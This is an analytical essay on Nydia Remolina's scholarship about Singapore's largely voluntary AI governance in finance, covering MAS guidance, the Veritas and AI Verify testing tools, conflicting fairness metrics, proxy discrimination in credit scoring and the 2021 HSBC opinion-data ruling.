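# Nydia Remolina on Singapore's approach to AI governance in the financial sector

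## Remolina and the Singapore guidance she writes about

Nydia Remolina is a legal scholar at Singapore Management University (SMU) who works on financial regulation. Since 2019 she has written about how Singapore governs artificial intelligence (AI), especially in banks and other financial firms. Singapore has no general AI statute. Instead, its public bodies publish guidance and build testing tools with the firms that will use them. The most important of these bodies in finance is the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Over the years, Remolina has moved from praising this arrangement towards calling for binding duties in some areas.

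Remolina came to academic work from banking. According to the CV that Singapore Management University (2026) publishes, she worked from 2010 to 2015 at Grupo Bancolombia, a Colombian financial group, first as a lawyer for its treasury and derivatives business and then as manager of regulation and policy. She practised at the New York office of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, was a senior adviser to the OECD in 2017, and advised Bancolombia again until 2021. She joined SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance as a research associate in 2019 and became an assistant professor of law in 2022. *How to address the AI Governance discussion?* (2019), by Remolina and Seah, reports that the centre was funded by a five-year grant of S$4.5 million from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media and technology regulator. The text is a speech that the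 centre's head, Yihan Goh, delivered in Tokyo, and it lists the centre among the initiatives that won Singapore an international award for AI governance. Remolina's earliest text on the subject therefore describes a government strategy that her own employer was part of, which is a reason to read its praise with some care.

### General or detailed, voluntary or binding

How detailed a standard of this kind is and whether firms must follow it are separate questions. A principles-based standard states the aim and leaves the method to the firm, while a detailed one sets out the steps. Either kind can be a binding rule, which is a legal duty whose breach the authorities can penalise, or soft law, which is guidance that a public body issues and expects firms to follow, although a breach is not in itself an offence. For example, a statute that forbids lenders to discriminate without saying how to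 comply is general and binding, while a software checklist that any bank may use or ignore is detailed and voluntary.

In the 2019 speech, Remolina and Seah shift within two sentences from whether rules should be binding to how detailed they should be. They write that AI is "too new and too nascent to have firm rules", and so the government is right not to set a prescriptive one. But a rule can be binding without being detailed. The prospect of technological change is a decent argument against writing methods into law, and a much weaker one against a short binding duty to reach some outcome.

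By 2025, Remolina was sorting regulatory responses into three categories in her lecture slides, *AI Governance and Risk Management*: guidance, "adaptive" approaches (sandboxes, metrics, certification) and hard regulation. The categories mostly reflect how binding the responses are rather than how specific they are, since hard regulation includes both rules for a single use, such as robo-advisers, and the EU AI Act, which covers every sector.

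On the two scales, Singapore's main instruments fall roughly like this:

| Instrument | What it is | General or detailed | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT principles (2018) | MAS principles for AI and data analytics in finance | General | Voluntary |
| Model Framework (2019, second edition 2020) | Guidance for firms in every sector | General, with practical measures attached | Voluntary |
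| Veritas (white papers 2022, toolkit 2023) | Methods and software for checking financial models against the FEAT principles | Detailed | Voluntary |
| AI Verify (2022) | Tests and checklists for AI in any sector | Detailed | Voluntary |
| MindForge and banking handbooks (March 2026) | Worked practices for managing AI risk in finance | Detailed | Voluntary |
| MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management (October 2026) | What MAS expects of every financial institution | In between: aims, plus a list of controls | Not binding, though MAS can weigh compliance when it supervises a firm |

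Nothing in the last column is a binding rule. MAS can impose legal requirements on a class of firms by issuing a Notice, but it chose guidelines for AI risk management. Ordinary law still applies. Remolina and Seah point out that a firm that adopts the Model Framework must also obey existing statutes such as the Personal Data Protection Act.

### The Model Framework

Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, after a consultation that began the previous June. The Framework's two principles are that decisions AI makes or helps to make should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety come first in their design and use. It sets out measures in four areas for applying these principles.

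Internal governance comes first, and its purpose is to give named people, whether engineers or business staff, responsibility for an AI system. A firm can manage AI risk through its existing risk management or set up something new, such as an ethics review board. Top management and the board of directors have to support the firm's internal governance.

The next area is the degree of human involvement. A firm assesses what could go wrong if a machine decided alone, and the worse the possible harm, the more a person should take part. Remolina and Seah explain that a human should always make the final call in life-and-death situations. At the start of the same speech, they ask whether the listener would trust AI to choose groceries, set a pay rise or decide on a loan. Choosing groceries badly does little harm, so AI could presumably decide alone. Refusing a loan is more serious than that but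 less serious than a life-and-death decision, and the Framework leaves the lender to judge how serious it is.

Operations, the third area, covers the data and the model. A firm should know where its data came from, how it collected and curated the data, and how it keeps the data accurate. It should be able to explain how an algorithm arrived at a prediction, and to repeat and trace the result. It should record why it chose some features or models over others, so that it can show the record to a customer or a regulator.

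The last area is customer relations, where the concern is people who find the technology intimidating. The 2019 speech introduces the two guiding principles only here, as advice on how to treat customers. Remolina's 2025 article, *Mapping GenAI regulation in finance and bridging the gaps*, applies them to the whole Framework, which makes more sense because whether a decision is fair depends on the data and the model before anyone talks to the customer. She also describes a companion guide with questions and practical examples that firms can use to compare their own practice with the Framework.

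### The FEAT principles

MAS had already published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for the financial sector in 2018. Remolina's slides cover each principle in a line or so.

Fairness covers justifiability, accuracy and bias. If a bank's model turns down one group of applicants more often than another, the bank should have a reason it can defend, and it should check the data and the model for errors and bias. This does not ban unequal results, so much depends on which reasons count as good ones.

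Decisions that a model drives should be at least ethically equivalent to human decisions and aligned with them. If a refusal would have been improper coming from a loan officer, a bank can't excuse it by saying that software made it.

Accountability is both internal and external. Somebody inside the bank must answer for the use of the model, and the bank must answer to the people the model's decisions affect. External accountability means little unless those people have some way to query a decision.

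Transparency concerns what the bank tells "data subjects", the people whose data it uses, and how well it can explain a model's mechanics or its consequences. Remolina's slide joins those two with "and/or", so on that wording a bank could tell an applicant what a credit score means for the application without explaining how the model produced it.

How much work all this takes depends on materiality, meaning how much is at stake. Remolina lists the system's role in the decision, the model's complexity, and the effects on stakeholders, money and the firm's regulatory position. A complex model that refuses loans without human oversight needs far more attention than one that picks which customers get a marketing email. The bank assesses its own product, and because the principles are voluntary, it is not required to show anyone the result.

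### Project MindForge and the handbooks of 2026

The FEAT principles predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Generative models create new problems, such as what Remolina calls "financial hallucinations", where a model states something false about a risk or gives a customer wrong advice through a chatbot. She objects that Veritas didn't account for these errors because its designers had predictive models in mind.

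MAS and a group of financial firms took this up in Project MindForge, which grew out of Veritas. Their white paper of November 2023 set out seven dimensions of risk:

- accountability and governance
- monitoring and stability
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and bias
- legal and regulatory
- ethics and impact
- cyber and data security

Four of these are the FEAT principles under longer names. Monitoring, legal risk and security are additions. This fits the project's finding, as Remolina reports it, that FEAT remained broadly relevant but needed enhancement. The white paper covers risks throughout a system's life, from design and data acquisition to the use of its output. It recommends guardrails such as keeping a human in the loop and vetting AI from outside suppliers.

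The second phase brought in insurers and capital market firms. It ended on 20 March 2026, when MAS published a toolkit developed with a consortium of 24 members. The main part is an operational handbook, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes in *From principles to practice*. It has sections on oversight, risk management, the life cycle of an AI system and "enablers" such as skills and infrastructure. These sections contain 17 "Considerations", each with practices that a firm can adapt to its business. Case studies from participating firms accompany the handbook. On 24 March, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia describes it in *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, and says it comes with a spreadsheet showing the stage where each guardrail belongs and the controls a bank could adopt.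 The worked cases are document summarisation and code generation, which are not among the riskiest uses.

In July, MAS, financial institutions and fintech firms published a separate white paper on safeguards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Xinhua covered it in *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Under the safeguards, a system verifies and records each action an agent proposes, and checks it against the agent's mandate and risk limits, before the agent can act. Firms have tried this approach in payments, wealth management and client advisory work, among other areas.

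In under eight years, the guidance went from four nouns to a spreadsheet of controls. It became much more detailed but barely moved on the other scale.

### The MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management

The Guidelines might show some movement on force. MAS consulted on them from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026, as Tan reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). As of December 2026, they have not taken effect. Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027, and firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the 2027 sections cover oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 sections cover life cycle controls and staff capability. MAS had first proposed a single 12-month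 transition, according to the law firm Linklaters, so firms gained a year for what is probably the more laborious half.

The Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability for oversight, management of AI risk across the life cycle, management of risk from third-party AI, and effort in proportion to the risk. The broadcaster CNA reported in *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) that a financial institution stays accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if somebody else developed or operates it. Remolina's 2025 slides had listed the division of responsibility between vendors and financial institutions as a topic for discussion, and MAS has now answered at least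 the institutions' side of that question.

The November 2025 draft is more specific about the daily work. In Hogan Lovells' summary, a bank would first list every place where it uses AI. It would then rate each use by impact (what happens if the system fails), complexity, and reliance (how much autonomy the system has and how closely people watch it). The rating would determine how much testing and explanation that use requires. The bank would also document development well enough for an independent reviewer to understand the system and perhaps reproduce its results. A firm that has not built AI into its business processes would need only basic policies.

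The draft repeats the materiality idea from FEAT but adds an inventory and records that a supervisor can ask to see. It places evaluation and testing among the life cycle controls. If the final text keeps that order, the part closest to the model testing Remolina has called for will also have the latest date. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what else firms need for AI agents.

### What happens to a firm that ignores the guidance

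Breaching MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and brings no civil penalty, according to *Consequences of regulatory breach* by the law firm Baker McKenzie. That publication covers the guidelines on outsourcing, technology risk and business continuity, but the AI Guidelines are the same class of instrument. How well a firm observes guidelines can still affect MAS's overall risk assessment of that firm. A bank has good reason to care about that assessment because MAS also supervises the rest of its business.

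Lawyers who advise banks seem to read the AI Guidelines this way. Before the guidelines were final, Hogan Lovells called them non-binding but predicted that MAS would become more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but still described detailed controls that firms "must adopt". That wording is strictly wrong, because the guidelines are non-binding. These readings also deserve somewhat less weight because law firms sell compliance work, and the Hogan Lovells note ends by offering it.

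Remolina had made a similar point in her 2025 article. She writes that MAS encourages institutions to assess credit scoring through Veritas but does not oblige them to, and adds in a footnote that "there is an expectation in Singapore that the industry should comply". She doesn't say who expects this or what a firm risks by not complying, and she cites no source. The remark is plausible, and Baker McKenzie's account describes a mechanism that could make it true. But neither she nor Hogan Lovells names a firm that MAS has marked down for neglecting AI guidance, and there can hardly be one under the new Guidelines before October 2027. Remolina evidently did not think the expectation was enough, since she ends the same article by asking for rules with enforcement mechanisms.

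## The case for guidance and testing tools before law

Six years before she asked for rules backed by enforcement, Remolina and Josephine Seah wrote the 2019 speech that defended doing without them. They wrote it for Goh, their dean, and the "I" in it refers to him. They were junior researchers writing for their dean to deliver abroad, so the speech is poor evidence of what either of them privately thought. But its argument is a serious one, and Singapore's officials were still making a version of it in 2025.

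### The 2019 argument

Remolina and Seah first argue that AI was too new for firm rules. They add that legislation has lagged behind new technology since the internet arrived, and they present the Model Framework, which stresses practical measures, as a response. The lag favours guidance only if officials can revise guidance faster than a parliament can revise a statute. Singapore's officials could, since the second edition of the Framework came out a year after the first. But a slow legislature is also a reason to start drafting laws early, which Remolina and Seah don't discuss.

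The next part of the argument is that firms cooperate with the government by helping to write the guidance, trying it out in a pilot, and reporting what works. Regulators learn the limits of the technology from this, and therefore what any eventual rules should contain. Firms have a reason to take part because following the Framework helps them show that they handle personal data accountably. This part is the easiest to check, because later pilots left a record of who took part and what they reported.

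The last step in the argument is that clients won't use a product they don't trust, so a business has to explain to them how AI gets them good results. Customers who understand the technology adopt it more readily, and firms use the information this produces to improve their products. That is plausible for a shopping app but much less so for a loan. An applicant sees only the decision on her own application and can't tell whether the model turns down people like her more often than others, so she can't punish the lender for it.

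These arguments leave room for later legislation. Remolina and Seah note that no government's AI initiative was yet a rule or regulation, but they forecast that this would probably change as people came to understand AI's long-term social consequences. Their forecast held in the European Union, which passed its AI Act in 2024. In Singapore, MAS had gone no further than guidelines seven years after the speech.

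The speech also raises doubts. After calling the Model Framework a first step for the region, Goh was to ask, "is this enough?" According to the text, people can still misuse the technology however good a framework is. It mentions the theft of 1.5 million patients' particulars from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of healthcare institutions, where an inquiry found weaknesses that staff might have fixed before the attack. It also notes that companies are far better placed than ordinary citizens to use the government's open data. In one trial of home sensors, some elderly residents covered the devices with towels. These are good observations, but Remolina and Seah draw no conclusions about regulation from them.

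Their one worked case, a system built by the Singapore company UCARE.AI to estimate hospital bills, is weaker. According to the speech, the system brought a fourfold gain in accuracy over the previous method at one hospital group. The text offers no test result to support the claim that automatic prediction would "effectively" negate discrimination by income or insurance coverage. A model trained on past bills can learn any bias in them, and detecting that bias requires comparing the model's results across groups of patients.

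### Harjani's objection and the government's case

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, a Bloomberg journalist described Singapore as "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, replied that the country had an elaborate code of conduct and a "very light touch in terms of regulation", which left room to adapt. Manoj Harjani opened his essay *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025) with this exchange and doubted the light touch could last.

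Harjani thinks debate about AI governance dwells on accidental harm, such as bias in a model's training, and neglects deliberate attack. Somebody might fool the face recognition that controls a door, or the vision system of a driverless car, and such attacks are hard to detect. He also expects pressure from job losses. In February 2025 DBS, Singapore's largest bank, announced that it would cut some 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it brought AI into its operations. He doesn't call for a statute, though, and writes only that it is unclear whether existing law and voluntary guidance are enough. He doesn't name a harm that a binding rule would have prevented. His point about attackers does expose a gap in the 2019 argument, because customers may trust a system that is vulnerable to attack.

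The government had made its own case a few months earlier in *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the civil service journal Ethos. Officials argued that nobody can anticipate every risk, that laws passed too early may not work, and that existing law already covers some of the harm. For example, the authorities can order corrections to false news online whether or not AI produced it, and a recent change to the Penal Code covers threats to distribute intimate images. They said they would keep assessing whether Singapore needed a general AI law.

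This improves on the 2019 version by saying what protects people in the meantime, but that protection is incomplete. One of the article's examples, on biased hiring, relies on employment guidelines, and none of the examples is about lending. Ethos also concedes that dealing with harm afterwards is quite different from preventing it through proper design, which Singapore mainly tries to do with its testing tools.

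### How Veritas measures fairness

MAS announced Veritas in November 2019 to turn the FEAT principles into checks that a bank could run on its models, starting with fairness.

The MAS official Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, describes an assessment in five parts, labelled A to E. In part A, a bank describes what the system is for and what a fair result would be. In part B, it examines the data and the model for unintended bias. In part C, it measures disadvantage by deciding which groups might lose out, choosing a metric, and comparing the groups on it. In part D, it justifies each personal attribute it uses, and in part E, it describes how it monitors the system afterwards. If the gap between groups is too large to defend, the bank changes the model or how it uses it.

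In the workflow Li sets out, the bank chooses its metrics and records its reasons before it completes the analysis. This makes it harder to look for a flattering number later, but still possible, because the bank is assessing itself.

HSBC tried the method on a simulated campaign to market unsecured loans. Foreign nationals had historically had a lower approval rate, so a model trained on past data might disadvantage them further. Hiding nationality from the model, the obvious remedy, increased the rejection rate for foreign nationals in the simulation. HSBC could therefore justify keeping nationality as an input, as Jamieson and Lai (2021) report in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*. They add that the method had not yet been shown to work outside simulated studies.

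The software automates the measuring. Its documentation, *Veritas Toolkit* on the software repository PyPI, gives a credit scoring example in which the user groups borrowers by sex and marital status and sets a fairness threshold. The program compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. It calculates how much performance the model would lose to narrow the gap between groups, and which variables contribute most to the bias. It also offers corrections, such as reweighting the data or moving the approval threshold. If the user doesn't choose a main fairness metric, the software selects one, so a bank could adopt a definition of fairness without considering it.

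In January 2021 the consortium of MAS and its industry partners, which then had 25 members, published two white papers and code for credit scoring and customer marketing, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Five more papers in February 2022 added methods for ethics, accountability and transparency. MAS released the first version of the toolkit with them, but it automated only the fairness metrics. Version 2.0, which covers all four principles, came out in June 2023.

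Seven financial institutions, including DBS, HSBC and Standard Chartered, had by then tried to fit the method into their own governance. According to MAS, the main lessons were that firms need one consistent framework across the countries where they operate, should match the amount of governance to the risk of each use, and should train their staff. These lessons are sensible but rather thin, and MAS doesn't mention in its announcement any gap that a bank found or any lending model that a bank changed.

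The pilots support part of the 2019 argument, since firms that helped design the guidance also used it and reported back. But MAS had picked these firms from the consortium, and nearly all were large, so the pilots provide little evidence about small lenders outside the consortium.

### Why two definitions of fairness can conflict

Choosing the metric is the hardest part of an assessment. In a 2022 post on the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) blog, Remolina observed that almost everybody agrees AI should be fair, but statisticians have many definitions of fairness that are often incompatible with one another or don't match discrimination law.

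Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the same loan, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 140 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the lender satisfies a metric called equal opportunity. But it approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. The PyPI documentation for the toolkit's first version uses equal opportunity in its credit scoring example.

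The lender could equalise the approval rates in several ways:

| Policy | Men approved | Women approved | Good borrowers approved | Non-repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 80 | 60 | All 80 men, all 60 women | None |
| Approve 70 of each | 70 | 70 | 70 of 80 men, all 60 women | 0 of 20 men, 10 of 40 women |
| Approve 80 of each | 80 | 80 | All 80 men, all 60 women | 0 of 20 men, 20 of 40 women |

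If the lender approves 70 men and 70 women, ten creditworthy men are refused loans. If it approves 80 of each, every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, so equal opportunity and demographic parity both hold. But half the women who would default also get loans, while none of the men who would default do. Those loans cost the lender money, and a default may also hurt the borrower.

Algebra shows that this result is not a coincidence. Suppose a lender approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would not, with the same *t* and *f* for both sexes. If a share *b* of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), which equals *f* + (*t* − *f*)*b*. Here *b* is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, so their approval rates differ by 0.2(*t* − *f*). The rates are equal only when *t* = *f*, which means the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally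 often and does no better than choosing at random.

As long as the groups repay at different rates, no useful model can treat good borrowers in both groups alike, treat bad borrowers in both groups alike and approve both groups equally often. Somebody has to decide which of these to give up. That decision might depend on why fewer of the women would repay. If employers underpay them, for instance, the perfect lender passes that unfairness on. Veritas makes a bank write its choice down, which is useful, but leaves the choice to the bank.

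The example also assumes foresight that real lenders lack. They see repayment only for the people they lent to, so a test on past loans can easily miss good borrowers whom the bank wrongly refused.

### Audits without standards or rules on independence

Conflicting metrics were part of a broader complaint in Remolina's 2022 post. A company knows far more about its algorithm than its customers or regulators do, and can exploit that. An algorithmic audit is supposed to narrow the gap. The auditor might check the company's governance, test the algorithm's outputs or inspect its design. Auditors might act for the company, for a regulator or on their own initiative.

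Remolina compares AI auditing with financial auditing. A financial auditor checks a company's statements against accepted accounting principles, but an AI auditor in 2022 had no comparable standard. Two auditors could apply different fairness metrics to the same credit model and reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule. There were also no rules on auditors' independence, even though many auditors work for the company whose system they review. She concludes that audits could cost a lot without adding trust or protecting consumers, and that regulators should step in.

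She thought Singapore had made a start with Veritas and AI Verify, which IMDA and the data protection regulator launched in May 2022. She counted ten companies that had already tested AI Verify and given feedback. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the same ten were among the companies the authorities consulted while developing it. The ten included UCARE.AI, the company from the 2019 speech, and DBS, Standard Chartered and Google, which also worked on Veritas. The cooperation that Remolina and Seah praised was real, but it repeatedly involved the same few companies.

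### What AI Verify and Project Moonshot add

AI Verify combines technical tests with process checks. The tests assess whether a model's owner can explain what drives an output, whether the model copes with unexpected inputs, and whether attributes such as gender bias its results. The process checks require evidence of how the firm runs the system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 106 process checks under 11 principles, and six of these checks concern fairness. Some require only paperwork. For example, one transparency check requires an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, so a firm with a good policy and poor communication could pass it.

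AI Verify gives auditors a common procedure, so they can compare results from two firms that run the same test on similar models. But it has no pass mark. Companies set their own benchmarks and usually test themselves, and *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI site, warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. Remolina's post described the toolkit as a way to demonstrate responsible AI objectively and verifiably. That is too generous, because she herself complained that standards and independence were missing, and AI Verify supplies part of a standard but does nothing about independence.

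The first toolkit was also built for models that predict or classify, and according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), it could not test generative AI. The foundation launched Project Moonshot for that purpose in May 2024. Moonshot tests applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with benchmarks, which are sets of exam-like questions. One question is whether nasi lemak, a local coconut rice dish, is an Indian dish served with braised chicken. The benchmarks cover inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. In April 2025 the foundation combined Veritas with AI Verify so that a bank could run the general and financial tests from one place.

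In October 2026 Singapore's IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported. The AI Verify Foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, standing, finances and readiness before accrediting it for 12 months. This partly addresses Remolina's worry about the quality of auditors, but the foundation doesn't list independence from the client among its criteria, and the scheme doesn't cover audits of governance.

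### The limits Remolina found by 2025

Remolina returned to the subject in *AI governance and algorithmic auditing in financial institutions* (2025). She credits Veritas, AI Verify, Moonshot and MindForge with moving from abstract principles to measurable standards for particular uses. She also finds that they help standardise audits and build trust between financial institutions and regulators. She finds it notable that regulators lead the work, collaborate with industry and focus on specific high-risk uses such as credit scoring and fraud detection.

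Remolina now counts the tools' voluntary nature as a limitation, though in 2019 it had been an advantage. The change makes sense because the lender most likely to have a discriminatory model also has the most to lose from testing it. The AI Verify Foundation runs a sandbox that matches companies using generative AI with outside testers. IMDA is involved and sector regulators may observe, but even companies that volunteer can decline to have sector regulators present. If many do, regulators will learn less from the sandbox than Remolina and Seah expected.

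The second limit is that auditors still have no universally accepted standard. In 2026 Singapore proposed an international one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The standard should make the results of such tests easier to compare, but it won't specify which fairness metric a bank should use for a credit score.

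She also criticises audits for concentrating on the model. She argues that they should cover the organisation around it too, because how staff use and interpret AI outputs matters just as much for risk. AI Verify has nine checks on human agency and oversight, but they mostly concern whether the system lets people decide or take control, and they don't record what people then do. In the perfect lender example, if loan officers overrule the model for ten of the 60 women it approves and for none of the men, ten good borrowers lose their loans because they are women. A test of the model's outputs would still find that it treats good borrowers alike.

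## The case for mandatory duties in credit scoring

In *The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2022), Remolina argued that regulators were leaving lenders free not to test their models at all. This was a more basic complaint than the one she made in 2025, that audits look too narrowly at the model. The 2022 paper is 25 pages long, and her CV still listed it as a working paper in January 2026.

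Algorithmic credit scoring uses machine learning, often on unconventional data such as social media posts or a phone's location, to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. It can bring credit to people whom banks have ignored. Remolina accepts this, but after comparing the approaches of jurisdictions including Kenya, Brazil, Singapore and the United States, she concludes that none solves the problems with algorithmic scoring. Her abstract, which Public Citizen reproduced in *Remolina paper on the role of financial regulators*, contains five proposals, some of which would bind lenders and some of which would mainly give them better data.

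### What happens when a model can't see gender

Some regulators try to prevent discrimination by forbidding lenders to ask about gender or race. Remolina tested this approach on about 17,000 observations of loan applicants, using traditional and alternative data. Excluding a variable didn't prevent unfair discrimination, because other variables reflected it, according to SMU City Perspectives' *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (2022). The article doesn't identify the lender, the country or the type of model.

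Remolina's 2025 slides describe what looks like the same exercise, but she names no study on them, so the link to the 17,000 observations is plausible but unconfirmed. She reports that being male raised the likelihood of default by 1.23% on average, with everything else held constant, but doesn't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If women default 10% of the time, comparable men would default 11.23% of the time under the first reading and about 10.12% under the second. Economists usually report such effects in percentage points.

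When she removed gender from the model, the coefficient on education (the weight the model gives it) fell, because education was now partly a proxy for gender.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a woman without a degree has a 10% risk of default, being male adds two points, and having a degree subtracts four. Of 100 women, 70 have degrees, and of 100 men, 30 do. A model that sees both variables can get everybody's risk right. Without gender, it can only separate graduates from non-graduates:

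| Applicant | Number | Actual risk | Estimate without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a degree | 70 | 6% | 6.6% |
| Woman without a degree | 30 | 10% | 11.4% |
| Man with a degree | 30 | 8% | 6.6% |
| Man without a degree | 70 | 12% | 11.4% |

Graduates here default less often both because they have degrees and because most of them are women, who default less often than men. The model attributes both effects to the degree, so it now subtracts 4.8 points for a degree instead of 4. The new coefficient is *b* + *gd*, where *b* is the true effect of a degree (−4), *g* is the effect of being male (+2), and *d* is the share of men among graduates minus their share among non-graduates (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4). The coefficient falls, as it did on Remolina's slide.

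Dropping education as well wouldn't help much, because income correlates with education and would act as a proxy in its place. Remolina concludes that excluding protected variables "and their proxies" is ineffective. In practice she is probably right, because nearly everything a lender knows about a person correlates with gender a little. Her claim can't be literally true, though, since a model with no proxies at all couldn't infer gender. Education alone carries only about a sixth of the gender effect in the example, but a lender with hundreds of inputs could recover much more. Even the type of phone someone uses can be a proxy, as the Center for Financial Inclusion notes in *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches*.

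Remolina is less clear about whether she thinks the discrimination is against women or men. In the example, hiding gender from the model makes every woman look riskier than she is and every man safer. Including gender makes each estimate accurate but counts being male against an applicant. Either could be called discrimination, and she doesn't define the word on the slide.

A larger study supports the worry about women. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues simulated different legal regimes on data from a fintech lender and found that banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. According to the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, the data covered more than 300,000 borrowers, and in one simulation, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% while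 men's stayed constant.

Remolina attributes the failure of input restrictions to omitted variable bias, the effect shown in the table. Kelley and colleagues also find that this bias drives discrimination in traditional statistical models but not in machine learning, where excluding gender changes how developers select and construct the other variables. Restricting inputs fails in both cases, but the example above only partly explains why it fails in machine learning.

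This is a better argument against American law than against Singapore's. According to the Smith School of Business, the United States prohibits lenders from collecting or using gender in credit models outside mortgages, whereas Singapore allows both. A Singapore bank may already keep such an attribute and check whether applicants are better off, as HSBC did with nationality in its Veritas simulation.

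### Compulsory testing of outcomes

Remolina mainly proposes that all lenders periodically test their models for discriminatory results and correct what they find. It is unclear who would run the tests. Her abstract calls for a "testing supervisory process", which suggests that the regulator takes part, but The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI* (2022) describes a duty on lenders to test their own algorithms. If the regulator never sees the results, self-testing would have the weakness she found in audits that same year, when she complained that nothing guaranteed the auditor's independence.

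According to the Center for Financial Inclusion, a very simple outcome test needs only each borrower's score at approval, the actual default rate, and the attribute in question, such as gender. A lender that doesn't hold the attribute can't run the test, so a country that wants outcome testing may have to let lenders collect data they must avoid under its discrimination law.

A harder problem is that a simple comparison of default rates can make a fair lender look biased. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose risk of default is below 10%, and no one else. Of the 100 women it approves, 90 have a risk of 2% and ten have a risk of 9%. All 100 approved men have a risk of 9%. The women then default 2.7% of the time on average and the men 9%, so the women appear to have faced a stricter standard even though the cutoff was the same. The averages differ because most of the women were well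 below the cutoff.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on about 80,000 personal loans from a US fintech platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, which suggests that the lending decisions had favoured these borrowers. A supervisor comparing approval rates might have reached a different conclusion about the same platform.

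If the law required testing without specifying a measure, each lender could pick the comparison that makes it look best. Specifying only one measure would risk choosing a bad one. The duty would work better if lenders had to report several measures and justify any large gap, though this would make compliance more expensive, especially for small lenders.

### A right to know what the bank inferred

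Testing protects groups, but it doesn't help an individual applicant who thinks the bank has misjudged her. Remolina therefore proposes a right to know the algorithm's outcomes, including inferences and opinion data, so that borrowers can verify and challenge decisions.

In 2018 a man applied to HSBC in Singapore for a credit card, and the bank turned him down. He asked for its internal evaluation report and received a copy with five fields blacked out. Someone had typed one of them, and an algorithm had generated the other four from information such as his age, education, income and employment, and data from third parties such as other banks or the credit bureau. He took the matter to the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), whose deputy commissioner ruled for the bank in *HSBC Bank (Singapore) Limited* (2021).

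Under the ruling, the report was the applicant's personal data, even though an algorithm had produced some of it. The hidden fields were opinion data because the algorithm had applied business rules to the facts to produce a judgement, rather than copying the facts or doing simple sums. The Personal Data Protection Act lets an organisation withhold opinion data that it keeps solely for an "evaluative purpose", which includes deciding whether to award a contract such as a credit card. HSBC could therefore keep the fields hidden.

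The deputy commissioner explained that the Act lets people see and correct the facts that go into a decision but keeps the evaluation confidential. That line was reasonable when the evaluation was a manager's private note, but it works less well for a scoring system. The applicant could have had HSBC correct a wrongly recorded salary, but if the algorithm had inferred from his correct salary and job history that his income was unstable, he would have had no right to see or correct that inference. Remolina cites the decision in her 2025 slides as an example of the limits of data protection law.

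In *PDPC Issues Decision on Access Obligation and the Evaluative Purpose Exception*, HSBC's lawyers at Rajah & Tann called the regulator's pragmatism "exemplary" and said it made Singapore one of the best places to run AI systems. They had just won the case, so their assessment is not neutral, but they are right that the decision is convenient for lenders.

Trade secrecy and cost are the obvious objections to a right to know, and HSBC raised both. The deputy commissioner didn't think the hidden fields would let anybody reverse-engineer the bank's process, particularly as HSBC had already given the applicant a policy statement describing most of their content. He also found no evidence that answering the request was unreasonably burdensome. These remarks weren't necessary to his decision, and the applicant had filed no reply, so nobody argued against HSBC on these points. He treated the possibility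 of many similar requests as irrelevant, but a legislature drafting a general right could hardly ignore it. Still, he had seen what the hidden fields contained, and his remarks are the best evidence in the case that disclosure would do a bank little harm.

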